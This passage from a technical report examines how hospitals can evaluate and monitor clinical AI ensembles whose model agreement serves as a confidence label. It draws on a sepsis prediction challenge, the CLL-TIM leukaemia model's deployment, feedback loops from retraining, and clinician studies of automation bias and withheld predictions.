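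Less extreme failures can look like improvements too. When Xie and colleagues renamed one model's fallback from "Other" to "None", its unnecessary fallbacks fell from 10.2% to 6.3%, but the share of texts it handled correctly in both versions also fell, from 43.8% to 22.7%.

A hospital therefore needs test cases in which the software should fall back and cases in which it shouldn't. It should report how often the software fell back in each group. For an agreement gate, the software should fall back when the primary model is wrong.

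### Who deals with the disagreements

If disagreements are referred to a specialist, the specialist's workload depends on coverage. An emergency department with 200 predictions a day and 83% coverage will have 34 disagreements. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly six hours a day. A hospital should do this calculation before choosing referral, for its busiest hours as well as for an average day.

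*Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that combines a model that reads heart tracings with one that reads heart ultrasound reports. The software gives each case an uncertainty score based on the models' disagreement, their confidence and the consistency of its own reasoning, and refers the case for review if the score is too high. It referred 114 of 613 cases (18.6%), and its own answers were less accurate on those cases than on the rest. But the score doesn't include how serious the condition is, so a specialist who reviewed the cases in order of uncertainty could reach a doubtful mild case before a doubtful dangerous one. The study also simulated the clinicians' responses, so it doesn't show how long the reviews would take.

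Whoever receives an alert needs time to act on it. In San Diego, Boussina and colleagues sent COMPOSER's alerts to nurses because emergency doctors may have 15 to 20 patients at once and might not have the patient's record open. The nurse could reply that there was no sign of infection, that treatment was under way or that they would tell a doctor immediately. After a reply, the software sent no more alerts about that patient for 8 or 12 hours. The two emergency departments together had 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. Nurses left about 6% unanswered.

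Timing also matters. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* warns that interruptions, including AI alerts, break up doctors' work and lead to errors. It also notes that clinicians usually read a patient's record early in their assessment. Unless the patient is in immediate danger, a disagreement shown in the record at that point takes less attention than one that interrupts the doctor later.

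Doctors may refer cases to colleagues informally, whatever the screen shows. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors' attitudes to AI, found 18 studies in which most respondents thought that doctors who disagreed with an AI recommendation would use their own judgement or consult a senior colleague. Hospitals should allow for those conversations when they estimate the workload.

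Eventually the models will disagree when nobody is free to review the case, most likely at night. The hospital should decide beforehand how long the software waits and what it shows after that. For suspected pneumonia, it could show the guideline advice after 30 minutes. For a condition that can kill within the hour, it should show safe interim advice immediately and call the specialist at the same time. Sun and colleagues suggest that their approach could help out of hours, when the doctor present may not have the right specialty, by identifying cases that this doctor can handle with the AI's help.

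Tests of the fallback should also include cases that get the default answer because no specialist has time to review them. Suppose specialists are right on 85% of disagreements but can review only 20 of the day's 34. The other 14 patients get the primary model's answer with a warning, and that answer is right 59% of the time. The fallback is then right for about 74% of the 34 patients, but the hospital would report 85% if it tested only the cases that specialists had time to review.

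## Testing the signal at hospitals the models have not seen

A hospital that has measured its gate, set a threshold and chosen a fallback knows how the system works on its own patients. Another hospital may treat different patients, order tests at different times or store results in different fields. Any of these distribution shifts can change how reliable the high-confidence label is.

In two well-documented cases, moving to a new setting changed the signal in opposite directions. Seventy sepsis models agreed most at a hospital system outside their training data, where most of them failed. A 28-model leukaemia system gave far fewer high-confidence predictions after its developers connected it to a new record system.

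### Seventy sepsis models and a hidden hospital system

The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge is an annual competition in analysing clinical data. In 2019 the organisers asked teams to predict sepsis in intensive care patients six hours before clinicians would recognise it. They gave the teams 40,336 patient records from two hospital systems, A and B, and kept another 22,761 for testing, including every record from a third system, C. Each record held up to 40 measurements per hour of the patient's stay, and the models had to classify every hour as "sepsis" or "no sepsis".

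The scoring reflected how useful an alarm is to a clinician. A model gained points for predicting sepsis up to 12 hours before it began, lost a few for a false alarm and lost many for missing sepsis close to its onset. A model that never raised an alarm would score zero.

*Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (Reyna and Clifford, 2020) analysed the 70 most promising entries. The table shows the top three teams and two others.

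| Team | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I get your signature? (winner) | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 |
| Sepsyd (second) | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 |
| Separatrix (third) | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 |
| RadAsadi | 0.382 | 0.335 | 0.048 |
| CIS2216 | 0.156 | 0.136 | 0.193 |

The top five teams all scored below zero on C, so an intensive care unit there would have done better with no software. The test patients from A and B were also new to the models, but they came from hospital systems in the training data, so the usual test on held-out patients did not show how the models would perform on C.

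### How alike the models were

To compare two models' predictions, Reyna and Clifford used the Jaccard index:

similarity = hours in which both models predicted sepsis ÷ hours in which at least one did

The index ignores the hours in which both models predicted "no sepsis", which would otherwise dominate the result. Suppose two models raise an alarm together in 30 of 1,000 hours, and only one raises an alarm in another 30. They give the same answer in 97% of hours, but their similarity is only 50%, because both raised an alarm in just 30 of the 60 hours with any alarm. A hospital that relied on the 97% figure would greatly overestimate how often their alarms match.

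The models' predictions were especially similar on C, which Reyna and Clifford attributed to consistent errors by many of the methods. They also tried a weighted version of the index that compares the points two models received for each hour, so a difference near the onset of sepsis counts for more than one about a stable patient. On that measure, the highest-scoring models were more similar to one another than to the lowest-scoring ones.

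The most worrying result for an agreement gate comes from a third measure, Fleiss' kappa, which gives the agreement among many raters after allowing for chance. Among the highest-scoring models, kappa was high for most patients on B and C, though not on A. These models did well on B but badly on C, so nobody could have told the two hospital systems apart from the models' agreement alone.

The theorem that equates disagreement with error doesn't help here, because a new hospital can upset the calibration it depends on.

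The organisers tried hard to keep the entries independent, banning collaboration and disqualifying several teams whose code or predictions were suspiciously alike. The teams still made errors in common, as did the students who wrote radar programs in the 1980s. Reyna and Clifford suspect that standard machine-learning libraries made the entries more alike. The shared training records seem at least as likely a cause, since all the teams trained their models on records from systems A and B. System C may also have differed so much that no model trained elsewhere could have worked well there.

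### A stricter vote for system C

Reyna and Clifford then combined the models into a vote. They added models one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the vote's score on the training data, and stopped when no addition improved it. A model could be added more than once, which gave it extra weight.

For A and B, the vote raised an alarm if at least half of the chosen models did. For C, it required all but one of them. The researchers chose the stricter rule partly because C was new and partly because the models agreed so much there. This is the opposite of how an agreement gate works, since they treated unusually high agreement as a reason for less trust.

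They report that the vote modestly outperformed the individual models on all three systems, but they show its scores only in a graph. The result on C, where most models score below zero, is weaker evidence for voting than it sounds. A stricter rule raises fewer alarms, which is enough to bring a negative score up towards zero even if the remaining alarms are no good.

The rule also could do little about shared errors. It blocks a false alarm only if at least two of the chosen models don't raise an alarm, and on C the models tended to raise their alarms together. Reyna and Clifford say that the vote would have had more room to improve if the models had failed in different ways.

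A hospital would also have to know in advance that it needed the stricter rule. Reyna and Clifford chose it themselves, without using the scores on C, and would have preferred an automatic method.

### CLL-TIM, a vote of 28 models

Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL) is a cancer of the white blood cells. Most patients don't need treatment at diagnosis, so their doctors monitor them instead. But the disease weakens the immune system, and severe infections cause a third of deaths among patients, according to *PreVent-ACaLL*, a web page from CHIP, a research centre in Copenhagen.

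Agius, Brieghel and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning can identify newly diagnosed patients with CLL at high risk*, describe a system called CLL-TIM, the CLL Treatment-Infection Model. It predicts whether a patient will have a serious infection or start treatment within two years. The team used records of 4,149 Danish patients and worked hard to make the models differ:

1. They trained 2,000 models, giving each a random algorithm, random settings and its own selection of inputs. Half of the models predicted "infection or treatment", a quarter predicted treatment alone and a quarter infection alone.
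2. They discarded the weaker models and used a search procedure to assemble 29 groups of between 2 and 30 models.
3. They ranked the groups on accuracy and on how much the models within each group differed, and chose the best.

The winning group has 28 models, which use 84 variables between them. Twenty predict the combined outcome, five predict treatment and three predict infection.

CLL-TIM varies the algorithm, the inputs and the target outcome, but all 28 models were trained on the same patients. The 23 models trained on infections also share a doubtful label, because the team counted an infection whenever a doctor took a blood culture, whatever the result, and only about 10% of the cultures taken from Danish CLL patients were positive. If doctors take cultures more readily from some patients, all 23 may overestimate those patients' risk.

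The software averages the 28 estimated risks. An average above 0.58 means "high risk, high confidence", and one below 0.28 means "low risk, high confidence". Anything in between is a low-confidence prediction. The team wanted half of patients to get a high-confidence prediction, so they lowered the upper threshold until 20% of a validation group counted as high-risk, and raised the lower one until 30% counted as low-risk. They didn't base the thresholds on the consequences of mistakes, as a hospital could for the brain-bleed detector.

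In a separate test group of 646 patients, 261 (40%) had high-confidence predictions. Among these 261, patients rated high-risk had an infection or started treatment at 7.3 times the rate of those rated low-risk. Among patients with low-confidence predictions, the ratio was only 2.1.

Agius and colleagues took this as confirmation that agreement among the models is a reliable guide to uncertainty. But some of the contrast arises because the high-confidence group compares patients at the two ends of the risk scale, while the low-confidence group compares patients in the middle. Any risk score that works, including one from a single model, would show a larger ratio at the ends. The important test is whether the 28-model average does better than the best single model's risk estimate at the same coverage.

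### What an average of 0.58 can hide

Most of the models agree when their average is close to 0 or 1, but they may disagree when it is 0.58. The table shows four invented patients.

| Risks estimated by the 28 models | Average | Models above 50% | CLL-TIM's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 at 90% and 12 at 16% | 58.3% | 16 of 28 | High risk, high confidence |
| 28 at 59% | 59% | 28 of 28 | High risk, high confidence |
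| 28 at 57% | 57% | 28 of 28 | Low confidence |
| 5 at 100% and 23 at 49% | 58.1% | 5 of 28 | High risk, high confidence |

The first patient's label comes from a split vote. The second's comes from 28 models, none of which gives a risk much above 50%. The third patient gets no high-confidence label even though the models agree perfectly, and the fourth gets one even though most of the models give a risk just below 50%. The rule allows this last case, though it is extreme and probably never happens.

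Some split votes may also be legitimate. The three infection models and the five treatment models predict different things, so the two groups should vote differently on a patient with a high risk of infection and little need for treatment.

CLL-TIM's confidence is therefore better understood as distance from the middle of the risk scale than as agreement. That distance can still be useful, and a doctor may care more about the risk than about whether the models agree. A developer who wants to show agreement should report the spread of the 28 estimates as well as their average. The disagreement measure in the thyroid study would work, since it is zero for the second and third patients and large for the first.

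### Choosing patients for a drug trial

The team chose the thresholds to suit PreVent-ACaLL, a clinical trial that uses CLL-TIM to select patients. Doctors randomly assign newly diagnosed patients with a confident high-risk prediction to either three months of two cancer drugs, acalabrutinib and venetoclax, or the usual watching and waiting. None of these patients meets the normal criteria for treatment, so a wrong prediction can expose someone who would have stayed well to the drugs' side effects. The team required high confidence to limit that risk.

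The European trial record, ctis.eu's *PreVent-ACaLL*, lists 50 planned patients at eight sites in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. Recruitment ended between April and June 2025. The main comparison is designed to show that treated patients do no worse on survival without a severe infection 24 weeks after the start of treatment.

The only findings so far seem to come from blood tests. *Improved Innate Immune Function upon Preemptive Short-Term Acalabrutinib and Venetoclax* (Svanberg, Agius and colleagues, 2024) covers the first 15 patients. Several signs of inflammation returned to normal in the eight who took the drugs and stayed high in the seven who didn't. CLL Society's *Preventing Infections with Acalabrutinib Plus Venetoclax* (July 2025) said that clinical outcomes were expected in 2026, but none seem to have appeared yet.

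Even good results would provide little evidence about the confidence label, because the trial tests the drugs by comparing two ways of managing patients who all have the same label. To test the label, researchers also need outcomes for patients with other predictions, whom Agius and colleagues planned to follow. The untreated group is also small. If it has 25 patients and 18 of them have an infection or need treatment within two years, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 88%.

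Clinicians may also not know how to act on a predicted risk. In their review, *Artificial Intelligence in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*, Ghimpău, Timar and colleagues (2026) conclude that it remains unclear how a predicted risk of infection should affect the choice between treatments.

### Moving CLL-TIM into a hospital record system

An early test on German patients had already shown how much CLL-TIM depends on its inputs. The German records lacked any history of infections before diagnosis and included only 11 of the 33 laboratory tests that the models use. Instead of using the fixed thresholds, the team rated the top 20% of risks as high and the bottom 30% as low, which guarantees 50% coverage however poor the data are. Within two years, 56% of the patients rated high-risk had an infection or treatment, compared with 72% in a Danish test. The German patients also had milder disease, so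 missing data may not fully explain the difference.

In *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model*, Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues (2024) then connected CLL-TIM to a working Danish hospital record system. The system served two of the nine hospitals in the original research data, and those two had supplied 23% of the training patients, so the hospitals weren't really new. The patients were new, diagnosed from 2018 onwards, but the biggest change was in the records.

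For the original research, staff had entered important facts by hand into structured fields. In the hospital system, most of these facts existed only in written notes, which CLL-TIM couldn't read. Disease stage, which was never missing in the research data, was missing for 72% of patients, and IGHV mutation status, a key genetic result, was missing for 91%. The laboratory history covered less than a year on average, compared with about ten years in the research data.

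Only 25% of the 1,099 patients received a high-confidence prediction. The table compares those predictions with the high-confidence predictions in the original Danish test, using the published counts rounded to whole patients.

| High-confidence predictions | Original test | Hospital system | Hospital system, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High risk" and right | 43 of 60 (72%) | 67 of 115 (58%) | 39 of 63 (62%) |
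| "Low risk" and right | 71 of 85 (84%) | 143 of 161 (89%) | 142 of 160 (89%) |
| All predictions that were right | 79% | 76% | 81% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the precision of the "high risk" label, which selects patients for cancer drugs, fell from 72% to 58%. The "low risk" label became slightly more reliable.

Lower prevalence explains part of this pattern. Among patients with high-confidence predictions, 39% had an infection or treatment in the original test, compared with 31% in the hospital system. Even if CLL-TIM had kept its original sensitivity (75%) and specificity (81%), this difference would have lowered the precision of "high risk" to about 63%.

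Chance may account for some of the rest. The paper reports a confidence interval less than one percentage point wide for the 58%, which can't be right for 115 predictions. An ordinary 95% interval would run from about 49% to 67% and overlap with the interval for the original 72%.

The stricter threshold required an average risk of 0.65 instead of 0.58. It raised precision by about four percentage points and removed the high-risk label from nearly half of the patients who had it. Of the 52 who lost the label, 28 went on to have an infection or treatment. The team chose and tested the new threshold on the same patients, and they say it needs checking on others.

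High-confidence predictions were still better than the full set. The researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no predictions and 0 for random ones. It was 0.50 for high-confidence predictions and 0.29 for all predictions. The high-confidence label was still useful, but less so than before.

### The subgroup of 31 patients

CLL-TIM's results look much better for patients whose structured records included both the stage and the IGHV result. It gave 83% of these patients a high-confidence prediction, 31 in all. Of the 19 patients these predictions rated high-risk, about 18 had an infection or treatment, a precision of 94%. Agius and colleagues conclude that the system generalises well if these two variables are available.

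They may be right, but 31 patients are too few to show it. With 18 correct out of 19, the true precision could be as low as 74%. Also, 21 of the 31 patients (68%) had an infection or treatment, more than twice the share among all high-confidence predictions. At that prevalence, CLL-TIM's original sensitivity and specificity would by themselves give a precision of about 89%. Perhaps staff were more likely to record the stage and order the genetic test for patients who already looked worse.

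The hospitals have begun arranging for staff to enter both variables in structured form, which is sensible whatever the results for the subgroup. Structured entry would also help with the fallback. The standard risk score for this leukaemia, CLL-IPI, needs five variables, but all five were available for only 7 of the 1,099 patients, so a hospital using it as the fallback could not have calculated it for more than 99% of them.

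### Why agreement rose in one case and fell in the other

At a new hospital, a model can lose information or receive information whose meaning has changed. These two problems affect agreement differently.

Doctors at A and B might order a blood test for lactate, one of the measurements in the sepsis records, mostly for patients who look seriously ill. Models trained there would then learn that a recent lactate test is a sign of sepsis, whichever algorithm they use. If C ordered the test for everyone on arrival, the models would raise alarms for the same healthy patients, with the same confidence as before. This is only an illustration, because Reyna and Clifford don't identify what went wrong at C, but a mistake of this kind would explain why the models agreed even when they failed.

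If C's records had no lactate results, the models would have had less information. CLL-TIM was in this position. Some of its models replace a missing laboratory result with the median value, which makes the patient look typical, and others have learned what to predict when a value is absent. With few strong signals, the estimated risks move towards the middle. Agius and colleagues had seen this in their original study. When they gave CLL-TIM only the basic facts recorded at diagnosis, most of its predictions were low-confidence, and adding the history of infections and laboratory tests made many of them confident.

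The two studies also measured different things. The sepsis index compares yes-or-no alarms, while CLL-TIM's confidence is an average across its 28 models. Coverage may therefore have fallen without the models disagreeing more, for example if they all moved to an uncertain prediction of 40%.

So a gate like CLL-TIM's gives little or no protection against inputs that mislead every model in the same way, and only partial protection against missing inputs. Many of the patients who kept a high-confidence label also had no stage or genetic result on record, and the "high risk" predictions among them were less reliable than in the original test.

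### Checks before the label goes live

A hospital should start with a *silent trial*, in which the software runs on the hospital's live records but nobody involved in care sees its predictions. This tests the models, the data feed and the threshold together before any of them can affect a patient. Each site needs its own trial, because a good result on B was no guide to the result on C.

It helps to separate software faults from distribution shift first. Agius and colleagues ran CLL-TIM on patients whose records were in both the research database and the hospital system, then compared the risk, the confidence and the main reasons for each prediction between the two versions. When these differed, they looked for the variable responsible, which might have a different name or unit in the hospital system. They repeated this until the results matched. It was the slowest part of the project, but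 without it a wrong unit could have looked like a difference between patients.

The silent trial also needs *local labels*, meaning outcomes that the hospital has established for its own patients. These need care because they can depend on when and how often doctors order tests. The sepsis challenge dated the onset of sepsis partly from the time doctors ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, so a hospital that orders cultures sooner will appear to have earlier sepsis. CLL-TIM's infection label also depends on cultures, so if a site's doctors rarely take them, the software will seem to overpredict infections there even if its patients are just as ill as those elsewhere. Clinicians can find out how much of an apparent error comes from the label by reviewing a sample of full records without seeing the predictions.

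Testing is slow when outcomes take two years to appear. The Danish team avoided the wait by running CLL-TIM on patients whose two years had already passed, using only data from before the prediction point. This is a reasonable substitute for waiting if the hospital can reconstruct what the record contained at the time.

Getting enough patients is harder. To estimate the precision of "high risk" to within five percentage points, a hospital would need about 370 such predictions. At the rate in the Danish system, that would take about 3,600 patients, roughly as many as Denmark diagnoses with this leukaemia in 12 years. No single hospital can collect that many. A hospital can instead pool its results with others that use the same record system, or print the wide interval next to the label so clinicians can see how little data supports the figure.

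The results should be broken down by age, sex, ethnicity and which inputs are present for each patient. For CLL-TIM, the last of these is the most revealing. Coverage was 83% for patients with both key variables and 25% overall, so two patients in the same clinic could have very different chances of a confident prediction because somebody filled in a form for one and not the other.

### Tracking agreement and accuracy after launch

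The Danish team set up automatic quarterly checks on CLL-TIM. The checks track its accuracy and any changes in its inputs, its outputs and the main reasons for its predictions. This works well for a two-year outcome because a change in the inputs shows up long before the first wrong prediction does.

The monitoring chart for an agreement gate needs to plot separately how often the models agree and how often they are right when they agree. Software can update the agreement rate every day, but can update the accuracy only once diagnoses are available. The table lists the combinations of the two that should prompt action.

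| Agreement | Accuracy under agreement | A likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Missing inputs, or more borderline patients | Check the data feed and prepare for more fallbacks |
| Falls | Falls | Missing inputs along with a change in the patients | Suspend the label and measure it again |
| Steady or rises | Falls | A shared error, as on system C | Suspend the label at once |
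| Rises | Steady | Easier patients, or models that have become more alike | Rerun both models on a fixed set of old cases |

The sepsis challenge shows why a hospital should set an alert for a sudden rise in agreement, as well as the alert for a fall that most monitoring plans would include. Agreement may have risen because the cases are easier or because the models have started making the same mistake, and nobody can tell which until the patients' outcomes are known.

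Accuracy becomes harder to measure once clinicians act on the predictions. A "high risk" prediction from CLL-TIM counts as correct if the patient starts treatment within two years, so a doctor who starts treatment because of the prediction makes it correct. If the treatment instead prevents an infection, a correct warning may count as a false alarm. Sepsis models have the same problem, because an alert may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that later help define the case as sepsis. The Danish hospitals label CLL-TIM's predictions "research-use only", which should limit the effect for now.

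One remedy is to keep a comparison group of patients whose clinicians don't see the prediction, until someone has shown that seeing it helps. Another is to record what the screen showed and what the clinician did next, so analysts can at least identify the outcomes the software may have influenced.

### When models learn from their own advice

The same records may later become training data, a risk Diaz Ochoa and colleagues recognised in their heart-failure recommender. A retrained model would then learn partly from doctors' decisions and partly from earlier models' advice.

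In the earlier example, both models recommended drug A, although only 57% of patients did well on it, compared with 90% on drug B. Suppose these rates reflect the drugs' real effects, and half of the doctors who would have prescribed B now follow the software's recommendation instead. Each update then trains both models on the latest 100 patients.

| | Before the software | After one round | After two rounds |
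|---|---|---|---|
| Patients given drug A | 70 | 85 | 93 |
| All-patients model's estimate for A | 70% | 85% | 93% |
| Good-outcome model's estimate for A | 60% | 78% | 89% |
| Patients who do well | 67 | 62 | 60 |

Both models' confidence in drug A rises, and fewer patients do well. Nothing on the screen would reveal the problem, because the models agreed from the start and now agree more strongly. Checking the recommendations against current practice wouldn't reveal it either, since practice has moved towards the recommendations.

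Training the two models at different hospitals gives some protection, but this protection can weaken over time. Suppose the primary model suggests "pneumonia" for breathless patients with heart failure, and busy doctors at both hospitals accept the suggestion as the diagnosis. When the second model is next retrained, it learns from those diagnoses and becomes, in part, a copy of the model it is supposed to check.

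A hospital can slow this down by marking every record in which a clinician saw a prediction before deciding, and leaving those records out of the second model's training data. The drawback is that the remaining patients may be older cases or come from wards without the software. Labels from a separate source, such as a later scan or a laboratory result, are safer to train on than diagnoses that a doctor could have accepted from the software.

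The hospital should also keep a fixed set of cases that predate the software and have carefully checked outcomes, and run both models on them before and after each update. If the models agree more often after an update but are no more accurate when they agree, the update has made them more alike without making them better, and the old reliability figure no longer applies.

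## How clinicians act on low-confidence outputs

Even if a confidence label is accurate at a new hospital, it may not help patients there, because its effect depends on how clinicians respond. A doctor who sees a low-confidence label may check the case more carefully, disregard the software's answer or follow it anyway. A high-confidence label may lead the doctor to check less.

No published experiment seems to have shown clinicians whether two models agreed and then measured their decisions. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* comes close, but the clinicians saw only the combined answer of five models, not how far the models agreed. The useful evidence comes from experiments in which clinicians saw one AI system's probability, its confidence score or a notice that it had withheld its answer. Any conclusions about an agreement gate are inferences from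 these experiments.

### When the software withholds its answer

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 US clinicians nine cases each, based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were contributing, then chose treatments. They had no AI help with the first three cases. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of two groups. One group saw all of the model's predictions, and the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions the researchers had picked out as mostly wrong.

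The table shows how clinicians did on those hand-picked predictions, which were right only 10% of the time.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Condition present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the bad predictions undid most of the damage to diagnostic accuracy, but clinicians still missed more conditions than they had without AI, although that difference could be chance. They also missed 35% more of the treatments that patients needed, a statistically significant increase.

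Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. That would be surprising, because they all had to correctly answer a question about what the message meant before continuing the survey. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the remaining predictions drew attention away from the missing one, or that the message made the case seem harder and led clinicians to overthink it. Clinicians did rate these cases as slightly more difficult (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI).

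The study doesn't report an override rate, but the accuracy figures imply that it was between 46% and 66%, since the diagnoses were yes-or-no and clinicians were right 56% of the time about predictions that were right 10% of the time. The median time for the whole survey was 19 minutes in one group and 20 in the other, so withholding answers had little visible effect on speed.

The comparison between the two displays is fairly strong because it was randomised. The comparison with no AI is weaker because doctors always saw the cases without AI first. The study was also an online survey, and doctors may be more careful with real patients.

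### What withholding would achieve in an agreement gate

The researchers knew the correct diagnoses when they chose which predictions to hide. An agreement gate would also hide many correct predictions, which help clinicians. When the predictions were mostly right, clinicians' accuracy rose from 80% without AI to about 85% with it.

These results allow a rough estimate for the 1,000 invented patients in the first section if the second model is built from different records. The table assumes that clinicians respond to right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, and that hiding a correct prediction returns them to 80%.

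| Outcome | Patients | Right without AI | Right if every prediction is shown | Right if disagreements are withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree and right | 760 | 608 | 646 | 646 |
| Shared error | 40 | 26 | 22 | 22 |
| False alarm | 120 | 96 | 102 | 96 |
| Disagree, primary wrong | 80 | 53 | 45 | 51 |
| Total | 1,000 | 783 | 815 | 815 |

The gate barely changes the total number of correct decisions. Hiding 80 wrong predictions prevents about six wrong decisions, and hiding 120 correct ones causes about six. In general, if hiding a wrong prediction raises accuracy on that case by 8 percentage points and hiding a correct one lowers it by 5, withholding helps only when the gate hides fewer than 1.6 correct predictions for every wrong one, and this gate hides 1.5.

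This estimate relies on figures that are uncertain by about 10 points either way, and it counts every mistake as equally bad. A gate that showed the prediction with a warning might do better or worse. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that hiding doubtful answers will improve care just because many of them are wrong.

### When radiologists see an uncertain probability

Showing clinicians the doubtful answer also has a drawback. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw an AI system's probability for each condition. The researchers then scored the answers against the combined opinion of five specialist chest radiologists.

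The AI system was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, and seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the system's. Yet their average accuracy didn't improve, and they took about 4% longer. Compared with seeing no prediction for the same kind of case, they did better when the AI system was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range.

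Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + *d* × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the AI system's output is among patients with the condition than among those without it. A perfect reasoner would set both weights, *b* and *d*, to 1 and calculate the ratio among patients who looked the same to the radiologist. The participants gave about the right weight to their own reading and too little to the AI system's. They also treated the system's output as independent of their own reading, even though both readings came from the same X-ray.

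Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow, decides that it is harmless and puts the chance of disease at 5%. The AI system's output for the same shadow is six times as common in patients with the disease. If the output is based only on that shadow, the estimate should stay at 5%. Treating the output as new evidence raises the estimate to 24%. Giving it half weight (*b* = 0.5) still raises the estimate to 11%, more than double the correct figure.

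The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Underweighting alone would not cause it, because the radiologist would still move in the right direction, though not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that for most patients, it would be better for either the radiologist or the AI system to decide alone.

An agreement gate could apply this finding by hiding answers from clinicians when the models disagree. But the respiratory failure experiment suggests that clinicians don't act as if a hidden answer never existed. They could also mistake a blank screen for a low-risk result, as they could with the COMPOSER sepsis model.

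### Do warnings make clinicians check more carefully?

There is some evidence that clinicians treat low-confidence outputs more cautiously. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked first alone, then with an AI system's answers, and then with answers that included probabilities. When the system showed a probability below 90%, clinicians trusted its answers less, agreed with them less and spent about 50% longer on them than when it showed no probability.

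The extra time doesn't seem to have made them more accurate. According to the abstract, high confidence led to overreliance and reduced accuracy, but this finding probably comes from a mistake in the results table. The table lists an effect of −1.5 percentage points (p = 0.020) for high confidence and −8.7 points (p = 0.675) for low confidence. For both to be correct, the high-confidence estimate would have to be 32 times as precise as the low-confidence one. If the two p-values are swapped, the estimates are almost equally precise, as they are for every other outcome in the table.

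On that reading, high confidence made no detectable difference, and clinicians were about 9 points less accurate on the low-confidence images. Images that are hard for the AI system may also be hard for people, so the warning may not have caused the lower accuracy. The study also wasn't randomised, and every clinician saw the displays in the same order.

Extra care helps only if the clinician can resolve the doubt. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research, outside medicine, in which showing people an AI system's confidence didn't improve their decisions because they also struggled with the cases it was unsure about. A doctor warned about a faint shadow may look again and still not know what it is, which is one reason to offer a test or a specialist as the fallback.

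Some clinicians follow a model's answer even when it is marked as uncertain. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a model's classifications of blood cells, each with an uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to wrong predictions (40%). The score was high for only some of those predictions, so the 12 responses include some in which experts followed an answer despite a warning and others in which a low uncertainty score misled them.

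Most of the evidence that people ignore confidence information comes from outside medicine. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI helpers, found that the helpers' stated confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched their answers. How much the confidence mattered depended on the quality of the explanation.

### What happens when a high-confidence answer is wrong

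The high-confidence label is also meant to let doctors spend less time on predictions that are probably right. *The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making* reports that physicians treating wrist injuries asked for an extra CT scan in 14% of cases with AI support, compared with 28% without it, and their diagnoses were no less accurate.

But the same relaxation is dangerous when the answer is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, told 27 radiologists that an AI system had suggested a category for each of 50 mammograms. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

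| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps of 37 to 60 percentage points overstate the harm from a wrong suggestion, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. A proper comparison would use the same radiologists reading the same images without help.

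In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, but the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade news report, describes an experiment in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI system failed to flag them. The readers also spent less time looking at those images, which is direct evidence that they relaxed their scrutiny.

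Wrong answers therefore lowered clinicians' accuracy by 10 points in the respiratory failure study, 24 in the skin study and 32 in the mammography study. The table uses these figures to estimate how many more wrong decisions the shared errors would cause among the invented patients.

| Loss of accuracy from a wrong answer | 40 shared errors (different records) | 112 shared errors (near copy) |
|---|---|---|
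| 10 points | 4 | 11 |
| 24 points | 10 | 27 |
| 32 points | 13 | 36 |

None of these experiments seems to have compared the same wrong answer with and without a high-confidence label, so it is unknown whether the label itself adds harm. Override rates give some idea of the risk. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports an override rate of 1.7% for predictions with 90–99% confidence, compared with 33% overall. At 1.7%, clinicians would override about 14 of the 800 high-confidence predictions. Even if every override caught an error, at least 26 of the 40 shared errors would get through. Radiologists at Stanford would have had a similar problem, because 23% of the brain-bleed detector's errors passed with full agreement.

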